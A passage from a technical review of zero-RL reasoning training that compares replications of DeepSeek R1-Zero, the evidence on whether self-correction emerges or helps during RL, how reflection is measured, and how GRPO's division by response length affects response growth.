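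Open-Reasoner-Zero and SRPO both report matching or beating DeepSeek's own 32B run in about a tenth of the training steps. This is true, but counting steps favors the newer runs, which used 8,192 rollouts per step to DeepSeek's 512. DeepSeek's 10,000 steps come to about 5.1 million rollouts, compared with about 9.8 million for the 1,200 steps of Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B run and over 8 million for SRPO. The newer runs may still have used less compute if their responses were shorter (SRPO's limit was 10,000 tokens, against DeepSeek's 32,768), but the step counts aren't enough to tell.

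Counting rollouts also helps explain a more important disagreement. Zeng and colleagues saw hardly any change in the reasoning behaviour of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, while the other two teams saw reflection increase in the same base models. Zeng and colleagues also used 8,192 rollouts per iteration, but mostly discuss the first 100 or so iterations, or about 0.8 million rollouts. Open-Reasoner-Zero's jump came after 5.6 million rollouts. In R1-Zero, the use of "wait" spiked after step 8,000, or about 4.1 million rollouts.

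I would not infer a threshold from these numbers, because the models, questions and measures all differ. But they suggest that a behaviour's absence from a short run is weak evidence that it will never appear. The amount of data may also matter. When Hu and colleagues trained on only the 7,500 MATH problems, reward and response length reached lower levels than when they used a more varied set of 57,000 problems.

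### DeepSeek's own smaller runs

DeepSeek tested the recipe on Qwen2.5-32B too, with nearly the same settings as for R1-Zero and a mixture of mathematics, programming and science questions. Guo and colleagues compare the result with their distilled model of the same size, which started from the same base model and learned from 800,000 examples:

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B after zero RL | Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 |
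|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The zero-RL model roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, but did worse than the distilled model on every test. Guo and colleagues conclude that RL on smaller models takes enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, but it shows that the 32B network can reason much better than it learned to through its own RL run. Perhaps the model rarely sampled the better solutions, so RL had little chance to reinforce them. If so, a small zero-RL model's traces may differ from R1-Zero's because RL reinforced different behavior, even with the same recipe. The distilled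 model's traces are probably closer to R1's, but it learned them by imitation, so they cannot show how RL produces such reasoning habits.

The supplement's "Key Findings" attribute both the failure of the 7B and 16B runs described earlier and the later successes at 32B, 230B and 671B to model capacity. This is discouraging for even smaller models, but it seems to contradict the results of Zeng and colleagues, who improved seven models of 8B parameters or fewer.

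Most of the contradiction disappears when the results are compared on the same test. DeepSeek judged its runs mainly by AIME, where the small non-Qwen models trained by Zeng and colleagues also hardly improved. Averaged over 32 attempts, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both finished at 0.2% and DeepSeek-Math-7B at 0.6%, even though DeepSeek-Math-7B had gone from 28.4% to 78.5% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.3% to 15.6% on AIME. DeepSeek's one successful 7B run also started from a Qwen model, so capacity is an incomplete explanation.

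### What makes a small run work

The difficulty of the questions matters a great deal, because GRPO needs groups that contain both right and wrong rollouts. Before training, Mistral-7B solved 21.2% of GSM8K problems and 4.2% of a sample from MATH. If every problem had the average success rate, eight rollouts would include at least one correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K but only 29% of the time on MATH. (Real problems vary, which makes both figures optimistic.)

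When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the harder MATH problems, its responses grew much longer, its accuracy did not improve, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, ended with lower accuracy when trained on easier questions, and on the easiest set its responses got shorter. Many questions were also too easy for the larger model in Zhang and colleagues' 32B run, where nearly half the groups of responses had identical rewards, typically because the model got every answer right. They began removing those questions after each pass through the data.

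Format rewards can harm training when a base model follows instructions poorly. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any response that did not put its final answer in a LaTeX box. A correct answer without the box scored below a wrong answer inside one, so training could reinforce the wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and then training collapsed. Training Qwen2.5-7B worked at first, but its accuracy later fell and its responses became much shorter.

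R1-Zero succeeded with a format reward, but DeepSeek's reward added a point for good formatting, and R1-Zero started from a far more capable model. Open-Reasoner-Zero had no separate format reward, but its scoring program read only the text inside the answer tags, so a badly formatted answer still received no reward. Its base models learned the format quickly.

The prompt has a similar effect, because its wording changes which responses the model samples, and so what RL can reinforce. Zeng and colleagues used a chat-style prompt for stronger models, but in preliminary tests it made weaker ones produce irrelevant or nonsensical text early in training. They gave the weaker models a plain question followed by "Let's think step by step" instead.

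A bit of SFT might seem an obvious way to teach a weak model the format first. Zeng and colleagues tried this on Mistral-Small-24B with a general instruction dataset, and found that more SFT led to worse results after RL:

| SFT steps before RL | Best average accuracy within 100 RL iterations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6% |
| 10 | 48.2% |
| 20 | 44.6% |
| 200 | 38.9% |
| 1,000 | 34.4% |
| 4,000 | 34.0% |

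In a related experiment, SFT on short mathematical solutions gave the model a head start but lowered the peak rates of verification and backtracking during RL. This supports DeepSeek's suspicion that conventional worked solutions limit what a model tries. The result may not apply to SFT on long reasoning traces, which Zeng and colleagues did not test.

Some advice from small runs fails on larger models. Hu and colleagues' 7B model reached its highest accuracy, and its responses lengthened the most, when they trained it without a penalty for distance from a reference model. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran zero RL on models of 104 billion and one trillion parameters. When they removed the penalty from the first stage of training on the 104B model, its reward eventually crashed. Something other than size may explain the difference, since they also used a different algorithm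 and updated the model on rollouts from slightly older versions of itself.

### Replications with public training data

None of these experiments can fully explain why base models respond so differently, because the models' developers have not released the pretraining data. Even DeepSeek had limited control over what its base model learned. Guo and colleagues say they did not deliberately add synthetic text to the pretraining data for DeepSeek-V3-Base, but that some of the web pages in it contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

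The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data for its Olmo models, ran zero RL on a 7B base model with about 13,300 math problems (*Olmo 3*, 2025). It first removed problems that overlapped with the pretraining data or the tests. Accuracy on AIME rose sharply in the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that. As with Zeng and colleagues' weaker models, simple prompts worked much better than a template with thinking tags, which the base model had seldom seen.

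The more informative experiment compares two early versions of the base model that differed in their midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, more selective mixture of text. The version with too little reasoning data did not learn to backtrack or verify its answers during RL, and its responses stayed roughly the same length. The other version's responses grew longer. This is close to the experiment needed to follow up the Qwen and Llama results, because the team changed the earlier data and applied the same kind of RL. But it compares only two models, and *Olmo 3* gives no rates for the behaviours, so it can't show how much reasoning data is enough or which kind matters.

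*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks the word "wait" through different pretraining and midtraining branches of one base model, and then through RL on base models with and without the word. DAPO, a well-known replication on Qwen2.5-32B, had presented the phrase "wait a moment" as emerging during RL. *Inherited, Not Invented* considers this an isolated case, given how often the word appears in its own measurements. It also notes that Tang and colleagues report self-verification emerging at a trillion parameters without saying how often the base model already used such words. The same objection applies to any replication that lacks a measurement from before RL.

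### Results by model

The table below covers the runs with data on length or self-correction. The last column mixes results from GPT-4o's labels, phrase counts and researchers' own reading, so the size of a change can be compared only within one team's results.

| Base model | Parameters | Team | Response length | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (two smallest) | 0.5B and 1.5B | Zeng and colleagues | Grew | Verification increased; subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold |
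| Qwen2.5 | 7B | Zeng and colleagues | Grew slowly | Common at the start, barely changed |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7B | Zeng and colleagues | Did not grow | Not quantified |
| Mistral | 7B | Zeng and colleagues | Grew through gibberish | Stayed rare |
| DeepSeek-Math | 7B | Zeng and colleagues | About 300 to over 1,200 tokens | Verification rose three- to fourfold |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | Zeng and colleagues | Grew | Verification rose three- to fourfold |
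| Qwen2.5 | 14B | Zeng and colleagues | Grew | Not quantified |
| Mistral-Small | 24B | Zeng and colleagues | Grew | Verification and backtracking rose from near 0% to about 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | Zeng and colleagues | Grew slowly | Common at the start, barely changed |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | Hu and colleagues | Grew, with a jump near step 680 | More pronounced after the jump, on reading |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | Zhang and colleagues | Grew on mathematics, then levelled off | Reflective phrases became more frequent |
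| DeepSeek's early test models | 7B and 16B | Guo and colleagues | Grew and became repetitive | Not quantified |
| Olmo 3, early version with little reasoning data | 7B | *Olmo 3* | Stayed flat | No backtracking or verification |

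## Whether self-correction is new after RL, and whether it helps

DeepSeek made two claims about the aha moment: that R1-Zero learned to reconsider its work during RL, and that reconsidering helps it solve problems. Other researchers have checked both claims by reading models' outputs from before, during and after training. The first model to check is DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's base model, because if it already reconsidered its work, R1-Zero did not learn to do so during RL.

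### Reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base

The small replications had shown that some base models reflect before any RL, but not whether DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, did. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* by running V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's own prompt template.

Some responses from V3-Base show reflection. One, to a question about Pascal's triangle, includes the stage direction "awkward silence", continues with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. Another, to a word problem about dog walkers, reaches an equation with no valid solution and sets out to recheck the conditions. A third uses the word "Aha!" to introduce an idea about a trigonometric identity, but doesn't correct anything there.

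The pretraining data make this less surprising. V3-Base learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues infer from this subject matter that the model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", which let it propose plausible solutions for RL to select from. They give no count of such text. The web pages included answers by OpenAI's models, but probably few long, self-correcting traces among them, since OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning. DeepSeek's own supplement therefore provides much of the argument against the more dramatic reading of the aha moment.

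Liu and colleagues also ran R1-Zero on the same questions and found more self-reflection than in V3-Base, but it is hard to say how much more. R1-Zero's correct responses averaged 4,965 characters, against 621 for V3-Base, which left eight times as much room for reflection. The main measure is also coarse, because a question counted as showing reflection if any one of eight responses did. If 5% of responses contained reflection, spread evenly across the questions, about a third of the questions would count.

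Their list of phrases also leaves out "wait", the word whose sudden rise DeepSeek later used to define the aha moment. The examples show that V3-Base could use "wait" in the right place, but DeepSeek's counts suggest that it rarely did.

### The Countdown experiment

If RL amplifies habits that a base model already has, a model without them should gain less from it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game where players combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Success depends more on searching through combinations than on knowing mathematics.

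Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both started with low scores and went through 250 steps of PPO with the same settings. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to rise sharply. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

To find out why, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the responses: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining, which means working back from the target, for example by looking for a number that divides it. Zeng and colleagues tracked the first three in their ten base models. Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times Qwen's size and still seldom backtracked. During RL, Qwen's verification and backtracking increased along with its accuracy, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

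So far this is only a correlation between two models that differ in many ways. More importantly, Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama the habits and trained it again. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown problems while displaying particular behaviours, then fine-tuned the small models on 1,000 of these solutions before RL, a step they call priming. One set of solutions showed all four behaviours, and others showed backtracking alone or with one other behaviour. Another set showed all four but contained only solutions with wrong answers. As controls, they used examples with an empty chain of thought and examples with placeholder text as long as the real traces.

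| Model before RL | Countdown score after RL |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no priming | About 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no priming | About 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, empty chain of thought | About 30 to 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, placeholder text | About 30 to 35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, all four behaviours | Matched or exceeded unprimed Qwen |
| Llama-3.2-3B, all four behaviours, wrong answers only | Same as with the ordinary set |

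Priming with wrong answers worked as well as priming with right ones because RL later showed the model which answers were right. Llama had lacked a way of searching that sometimes succeeded. Priming Qwen with empty chains of thought had the opposite effect, and the model stopped exploring the behaviours that had helped it.

In the Llama model primed with all four behaviours, verification and backtracking increased during RL, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. But each of the declining behaviours persisted when Gandhi and colleagues had primed the model with only that behaviour and backtracking. RL seems to have reinforced whichever of the available behaviours worked best for this game, and training on another task might reinforce different ones.

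### How much the starting habits explain

The wrong solutions still contain a lot of good Countdown play, such as correct sums, sensible candidates and comparisons with the target. The experiment therefore separates the behaviours from correct final answers, but not from general competence at the game. Placeholder text is a weak control because it contains no reasoning. Step-by-step solutions without backtracking would have been a stronger one.

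Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) later ran a similar experiment in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They primed one copy of each 3B model on solutions written as a dialogue between characters who question and contradict each other, and another copy on correct solutions to the same problems in a single voice. After 40 steps of RL on Countdown, the dialogue version of Qwen scored about 38% and the single-voice version 28%. The gap was wider for Llama, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps. Dialogue is not the same as backtracking, but the result makes it less likely that priming on any fluent reasoning would have been enough. An unprimed Qwen eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so priming mainly sped up learning in a model that already had useful habits.

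Gandhi and colleagues worried that their priming data were too specific to Countdown, so they repeated the experiment with mathematical web pages. They sorted documents from OpenWebMath by whether they showed the four behaviours, which were uncommon even there. Before RL, they trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of documents either with the behaviours or without them. During RL, Llama improved about as much as Qwen if it had been trained on documents with the behaviours, but improved little if it had been trained on the others.

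Qwen2.5-32B had rewritten every document as a question, a train of thought and an answer, with explicit instructions to include the behaviours in the behaviour-rich set. Llama may therefore have picked up Qwen's reasoning habits, with the web pages supplying mainly the subject matter. The comparison between the two sets is still informative because they had the same format and amount of text.

A base model can also lack more than habits. Liu and colleagues ran RL on the same Llama model and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged only 6.8% after RL alone, 14.8% when they first trained it on ordinary mathematical text, and 20.7% when they added question-and-answer pairs to that text. They had not selected any of this text for backtracking or verification, so knowledge and familiarity with the format evidently matter too on real mathematics. Gandhi and colleagues chose Countdown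 partly to avoid these factors.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours a model has before RL are a cause of its improvement under RL, and their interventions support this. They also suggest that some of these behaviours may be necessary. That is harder to defend, because Mistral-Small-24B went from almost no verification or backtracking to about 50% in Zeng and colleagues' run, without any priming.

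Even if a base model almost never corrects itself, a large run may give RL enough examples to reinforce. If one response in a thousand contains a useful second attempt, an iteration with 8,192 rollouts, the number Zeng and colleagues used, would contain about eight. A step with Gandhi and colleagues' settings (256 problems with four rollouts each) would contain about one. Llama's failure could therefore partly reflect a short run with small batches, and a base model's low rate of reflection doesn't rule out a high rate after RL.

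### Changes of course during training

Whether reflection improves answers is a separate question, because RL can reinforce a habit that accompanies success without causing it. The largest study of this question is d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. They sampled 80 checkpoints from these runs, each at four temperatures (settings for how random the output is), and collected just over a million traces.

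d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for shifts, points where the model abandons one approach for another. They counted a trace as having a shift only if it contained a phrase such as "wait" or "scratch that" and GPT-4o classified the reasoning that followed as materially different. Only 6.31% of traces qualified, and shifts did not become more frequent as training went on. For the 1.5B model, traces with a shift were correct 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for traces without one. The researchers describe shifts as "symptoms of unstable inference behavior", not a means of self-correction.

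The pooled comparison greatly exaggerates the effect. Rush Hour supplied about 83% of the 1.5B model's shifts, and the model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle with or without one. On the crossword clues, traces with a shift were correct more often (20.1% against 9.6%), although the difference was not statistically clear after adjusting for the clue. Mathematics gives a fairer test:

| Model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Gap after adjusting for the problem |
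|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% | −8.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 2.51% | 65.8% | 33.8% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.96% | 54.3% | 20.4% | Not reported |

The last column adjusts for the fact that models change course more often on hard problems, which they tend to get wrong anyway. This removes more than half of the raw gap in all three trained models. The remaining gap is still negative, but it does not show that changing course does harm, because even on a single problem, a model has more reason to reconsider when its first approach is going badly. If a quarter of the traces that start with a mistake recovered, they would still be less accurate as a group than traces that never went wrong. The right comparison would be with traces that have the same faulty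 start but no reconsideration, and counting finished traces cannot provide it.

The training runs also limit what we can conclude about R1-Zero from the study. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro started from instruction-tuned models, so this was not zero RL, and training improved accuracy on mathematics only modestly, from 31% to 35% in the 1.5B model, from 61.6% to 66.4% in the 7B model and from 40.2% to 48.4% in Llama. When RL changed the models so little, it is unsurprising that the rate of shifts stayed flat. For mathematics, they prompted the model to repeat its steps if it spotted an error, but the prompt also capped output at 750 tokens, which leaves little room for a second attempt.

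The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 probably suffers from a similar restriction. R1 answered only about 53% of the MATH-500 problems correctly in this setup, whereas the 32B model that DeepSeek distilled from it scored 94.3% in DeepSeek's tests. The most likely cause of R1's low score is a tight limit on length. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also give inconsistent figures for how often R1 changed course on these problems, between 0 and 0.25% in their main discussion but about 5% in their detailed results.

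They use a stricter definition for a true "aha" moment. The model must have failed on the problem at every earlier checkpoint and seldom changed course on it. At the current checkpoint, traces with a shift must then do better than traces in general:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shift}) - P(\text{correct}) > \delta_3$$

where δ₃ is a chosen threshold. In their search over thresholds, fewer than 1% of the mathematics cases qualified at any temperature. But they estimated both probabilities from eight traces per problem. If 2.65% of traces contain a shift and shifts are spread evenly, 81% of such groups contain none, and the test cannot find an aha moment in them. Some of the rarity comes from the definition and the sample size.

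### Making a model reconsider

An experimenter can avoid the problem of faulty starts by choosing when the model reconsiders. To do this, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran each problem a second time with an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

| Model and task | First pass | With the cue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | +8.4 points |
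| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | +6.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | −4.2 points |

On mathematics, the cue turned 50,574 of the 1.5B model's wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. Random variation in sampling would change answers about equally in both directions, so it can't explain the gain. The chance to write more might explain some of it. Three other wordings of the cue led to similar conclusions, but all of them told the model that something might be wrong, so the study has no neutral cue for comparison.

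The cue helped most when the 1.5B model had been uncertain. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, which at each token t is

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where p_t(v) is the probability the model gives to each possible next token v. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. After allowing for whether the first answer was right, an increase of one standard deviation in average entropy raised the odds of a correct second answer by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5, depending on the wording. Shifts that the model made unprompted did not become reliably helpful at high entropy.

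This is the study's most constructive finding, but it held for only one small model. In Qwen2.5-7B, entropy had no clear relation to the benefit, while in Llama-3.1-8B, higher entropy went with worse results.

Kim and colleagues changed a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activity of an 8B Llama model distilled from R1 into thousands of separate features. One feature was active on expressions of surprise or realization in conversation, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown problems, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model also compared its results with the target nearly six more times per problem and backtracked more. Strengthening randomly chosen features helped much less.

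This is the best evidence that something like reflection can cause better answers, although Countdown is a favourable test. The game is a search problem in which a model can check every guess exactly, so trying more combinations nearly always helps. In Kim and colleagues' statistical breakdown, increases in verification and the other behaviours they tracked account for only about a fifth of the improvement, and it is unclear what produced the rest.

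When Kim and colleagues suppressed the feature instead, accuracy fell only from 27.1% to 23.8%. The model therefore gained much more from extra amounts of this behaviour than from the amount it normally showed. This fits the results from the added cue, where prompting the Qwen models to reconsider helped them but their unprompted changes of course seemed to help little. Small models may be bad at choosing when to reconsider.

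### Reflection in larger reasoning models

Kim and colleagues also studied larger models, and their results look very different from those of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro. They collected traces from a later version of R1 and from QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects, and compared them with traces from instruction-tuned models built on the same base models. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count conversational behaviours in the traces, including perspective shifts, which are moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.

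After adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace, R1 was 21 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to shift perspective, and QwQ was 38 points more likely than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. R1 also shifted perspective more on harder problems. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which behaviours like this account for part of the reasoning models' higher accuracy, both directly and by encouraging verification and backtracking.

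Adjusting for length improves on DeepSeek's word counts, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL. DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 on long example traces, and Kim and colleagues included neither R1-Zero nor V3-Base. The link with accuracy is observational too. Reasoning models are more accurate and more conversational, but the same training process could have caused each separately, and a statistical model fitted to their outputs cannot rule that out.

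They also did a small RL run that is closer to R1-Zero, training Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with a reward for correct answers and proper format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and disagreements within the traces became more frequent, although neither was directly rewarded. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160, then declined as the model began to reach answers with fewer of them. A study that compared only the beginning and end of training could miss this rise.

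### What counts as reflection

Much of the disagreement comes from the fact that each team measured something different.

| Team | What counts | How they detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Any of ten words, including "wait" and "but" | Word count |
| Liu and colleagues | Phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", without "wait" | Phrase search combined with GPT-4o-mini |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Verification, backtracking, subgoal setting, backward chaining | Count by GPT-4o-mini |
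| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | A cue phrase followed by a real change of approach | Phrase search, then GPT-4o |
| Kim and colleagues | Conversational behaviours, plus the four from Gandhi and colleagues | Count by Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The choice of definition can change the result a lot. By d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's definition, R1 changed course in about 5% of its traces on mathematics. Kim and colleagues found a 21-point difference between R1 and V3, which implies a much higher rate for R1. The two studies also used different problems and token limits, but a definition that requires both a cue phrase and a new method will count fewer cases than one that accepts any move to another idea.

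Keywords and model judges disagree even on identical traces. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared the two on the 1.5B model's mathematics. The keyword search flagged 1.2% of the traces, and these were 4 points less accurate than the rest. GPT-4o flagged 0.3%, and these were 14 points less accurate. One detector makes reflection look nearly harmless and the other makes it look like a bad sign. (Elsewhere they give GPT-4o's rate at the same temperature as 2.2%, so the exact rates are doubtful.)

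Liu and colleagues show that each method can flag responses that contain no reflection. A keyword search flagged a response that said to increase a number k "and check again", which is only an instruction to repeat a step. GPT-4o-mini flagged a response that tried 496, found that it was not a multiple of 3 and moved on to 492. This is ordinary trial and error, with no mistake to reconsider. The researchers combined the two detectors to remove such errors, but the combination misses any reflection that uses none of the search phrases.

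How much a keyword search misses depends on the behaviour being counted. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's study, people read 100 responses without cue words and found no change of approach in any of them, but Zeng and colleagues found many checks in DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses that used no keyword. A model can recalculate a number without comment, but it usually states in its response that it is abandoning a method. Training can also make a behaviour less visible. Late in Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen run, the model stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A detector that looks for written verification would record a decline even though the model was still searching.

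Human judgments are not a firm standard either. On a set of 20 traces, pairs of d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's volunteers agreed about 70% of the time on whether the model had changed its approach. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 90%, but the majority is a weak reference when the volunteers often disagree. Narrower behaviours are easier to judge. Kim and colleagues report near-perfect agreement between Gemini and a human rater on verification (0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and high agreement on backtracking (0.92), but only 0.56 on subgoal setting. Findings about verification in Countdown, where a check is a plain comparison with the target, therefore rest on more reliable measurements than findings about insight or changes of perspective.

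### The evidence from R1-Zero itself

R1-Zero's self-correction fits well with the view that RL amplified an existing habit. V3-Base sometimes reconsidered its work, R1-Zero did so more often, and small experiments show RL strengthening useful habits when the starting model has them. A habit present in one of every thousand responses would have appeared roughly 5,000 times in R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts even if it had never become more frequent. DeepSeek was right that nobody had to reward reflection directly, but reflection was already present in the base model. These studies of familiar behaviours cannot settle whether RL can also create strategies that the base model lacks.

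Liu and colleagues did not report whether V3-Base's reflective responses were right more often than its other responses to the same questions. The reflective responses must have been right more often if the reward amplified reflection because it was useful. Without that comparison, we cannot rule out that reflection spread because it accompanied something else that helped, such as longer reasoning.

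Only one experiment has directly tested whether reflection helps the finished R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of those with and without reflection. Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others.

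This is weaker evidence against reflection than it may seem, because the reflective responses did better on the remaining questions, which were slightly more than half. R1-Zero also solves most MATH problems, and any question it always answers correctly counts as one on which reflection did not help, even though reflection could not have improved its accuracy there. If Liu and colleagues used the same phrase list as before, responses full of "wait" could also have been counted as having no reflection. The problem of faulty starts applies here as much as it does to the small models.

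A better test is possible because R1-Zero's weights are public. Researchers could stop its traces on AIME problems just before a reconsideration, then sample many continuations from the same point, some with the reconsideration and some with it blocked. Because both groups would start from the same partial solution, the difference in accuracy would measure what reconsidering contributes at that point. The experiment would need a lot of hardware but no new training.

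## Changing the training objective to explain length growth

DeepSeek took the growing length of R1-Zero's responses as a sign that the model had learned to think for longer. Some of the growth could instead come from the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates. Researchers can test this by changing a term in the formula and retraining a small model, which takes fairly little compute.

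### Dividing by response length

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. In that version, the software averages over the tokens of each rollout before it averages over the group. Liu and colleagues argue that the first of these averages biases training toward long wrong answers. Leaving out the penalty for distance from a reference model, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{S_i}{|o_i|},\qquad S_i=\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

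where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i, Sᵢ is a sum over those tokens, and ρᵢ,ₜ is the probability ratio for a single token. At the first update on a new batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The gradient, which gives the direction of the update, is then

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$$

where π_θ(oᵢ | q) is the probability of the whole rollout, given question q. A standard policy gradient, which aims only to raise the expected reward, has Aᵢ here instead of Aᵢ/|oᵢ|. It gives two rollouts with the same advantage the same weight, whatever their lengths.

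In a group of four with one right answer, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If one wrong answer has 200 tokens and another has 800, their penalties per token are 0.58/200 = 0.0029 and 0.58/800 = 0.0007, so the update discourages the long answer much less, although it is just as wrong. Among right answers, dividing by length favours shorter ones. With an advantage of 1.73, a 200-token answer gets 0.0087 per token and an 800-token answer gets 0.0022.

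Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that a longer response also has more tokens, so its total penalty does not shrink. They are right about the total, which is 0.58 for both wrong answers. But a standard policy gradient would give every token in both answers the same penalty, so the long answer's total would be four times the short one's. Compared with that, dividing by length does penalize long wrong answers more lightly.

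The effect on average length is harder to predict, because the division lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones. The positive and negative advantages in a group always sum to zero, so neither effect starts out stronger. Average length could still grow if wrong answers vary more in length than right ones, for instance because some of them end in repetition.

### Removing the division

Liu and colleagues call their corrected algorithm Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It drops the division by length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation in the advantage, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

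They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with each version of the algorithm, using DeepSeek's prompt template. At first, reward and response length rose together in both runs, as they had in R1-Zero's. After the reward gains slowed, responses kept getting longer with GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, as expected from the derivation. Dr. GRPO also limited length growth in a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematical pretraining.

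Both runs used the same reward and questions, so part of the growth under GRPO must have come from the training objective. But responses also lengthened under Dr. GRPO, so the objective does not explain all of it. Dr. GRPO also removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Removing the second division gives less weight to very hard questions, which tend to get the longest answers.

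*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compares GRPO's averaging with one that gives every token in a group the same weight, changing nothing else. With GRPO's averaging, Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced wrong answers that were much longer than its right ones, and training was unstable. A distilled 1.5B model trained stably. Its rollouts for the same question varied in length less than half as much as the base model's, so dividing by length made less difference to their weights. If this explanation is right, the bias should be stronger in zero RL, which starts from a base model, than in further training of a distilled one.

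The best-known result from Liu and colleagues comes from a separate run, in which they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, or 13 of the 30 questions, with responses limited to 3,000 tokens. A model specialized in mathematics can evidently improve a lot without very long responses. However, they report no matching run with ordinary GRPO, so this result is not evidence for the length bias.

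Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open PPO implementations they checked, including the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero and for an early replication by Zeng and colleagues. PPO's published formula does not contain it. They suspect that developers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every training sequence has the same length. The growth in Open-Reasoner-Zero's responses is therefore not independent evidence, even though Hu and colleagues used a different algorithm.

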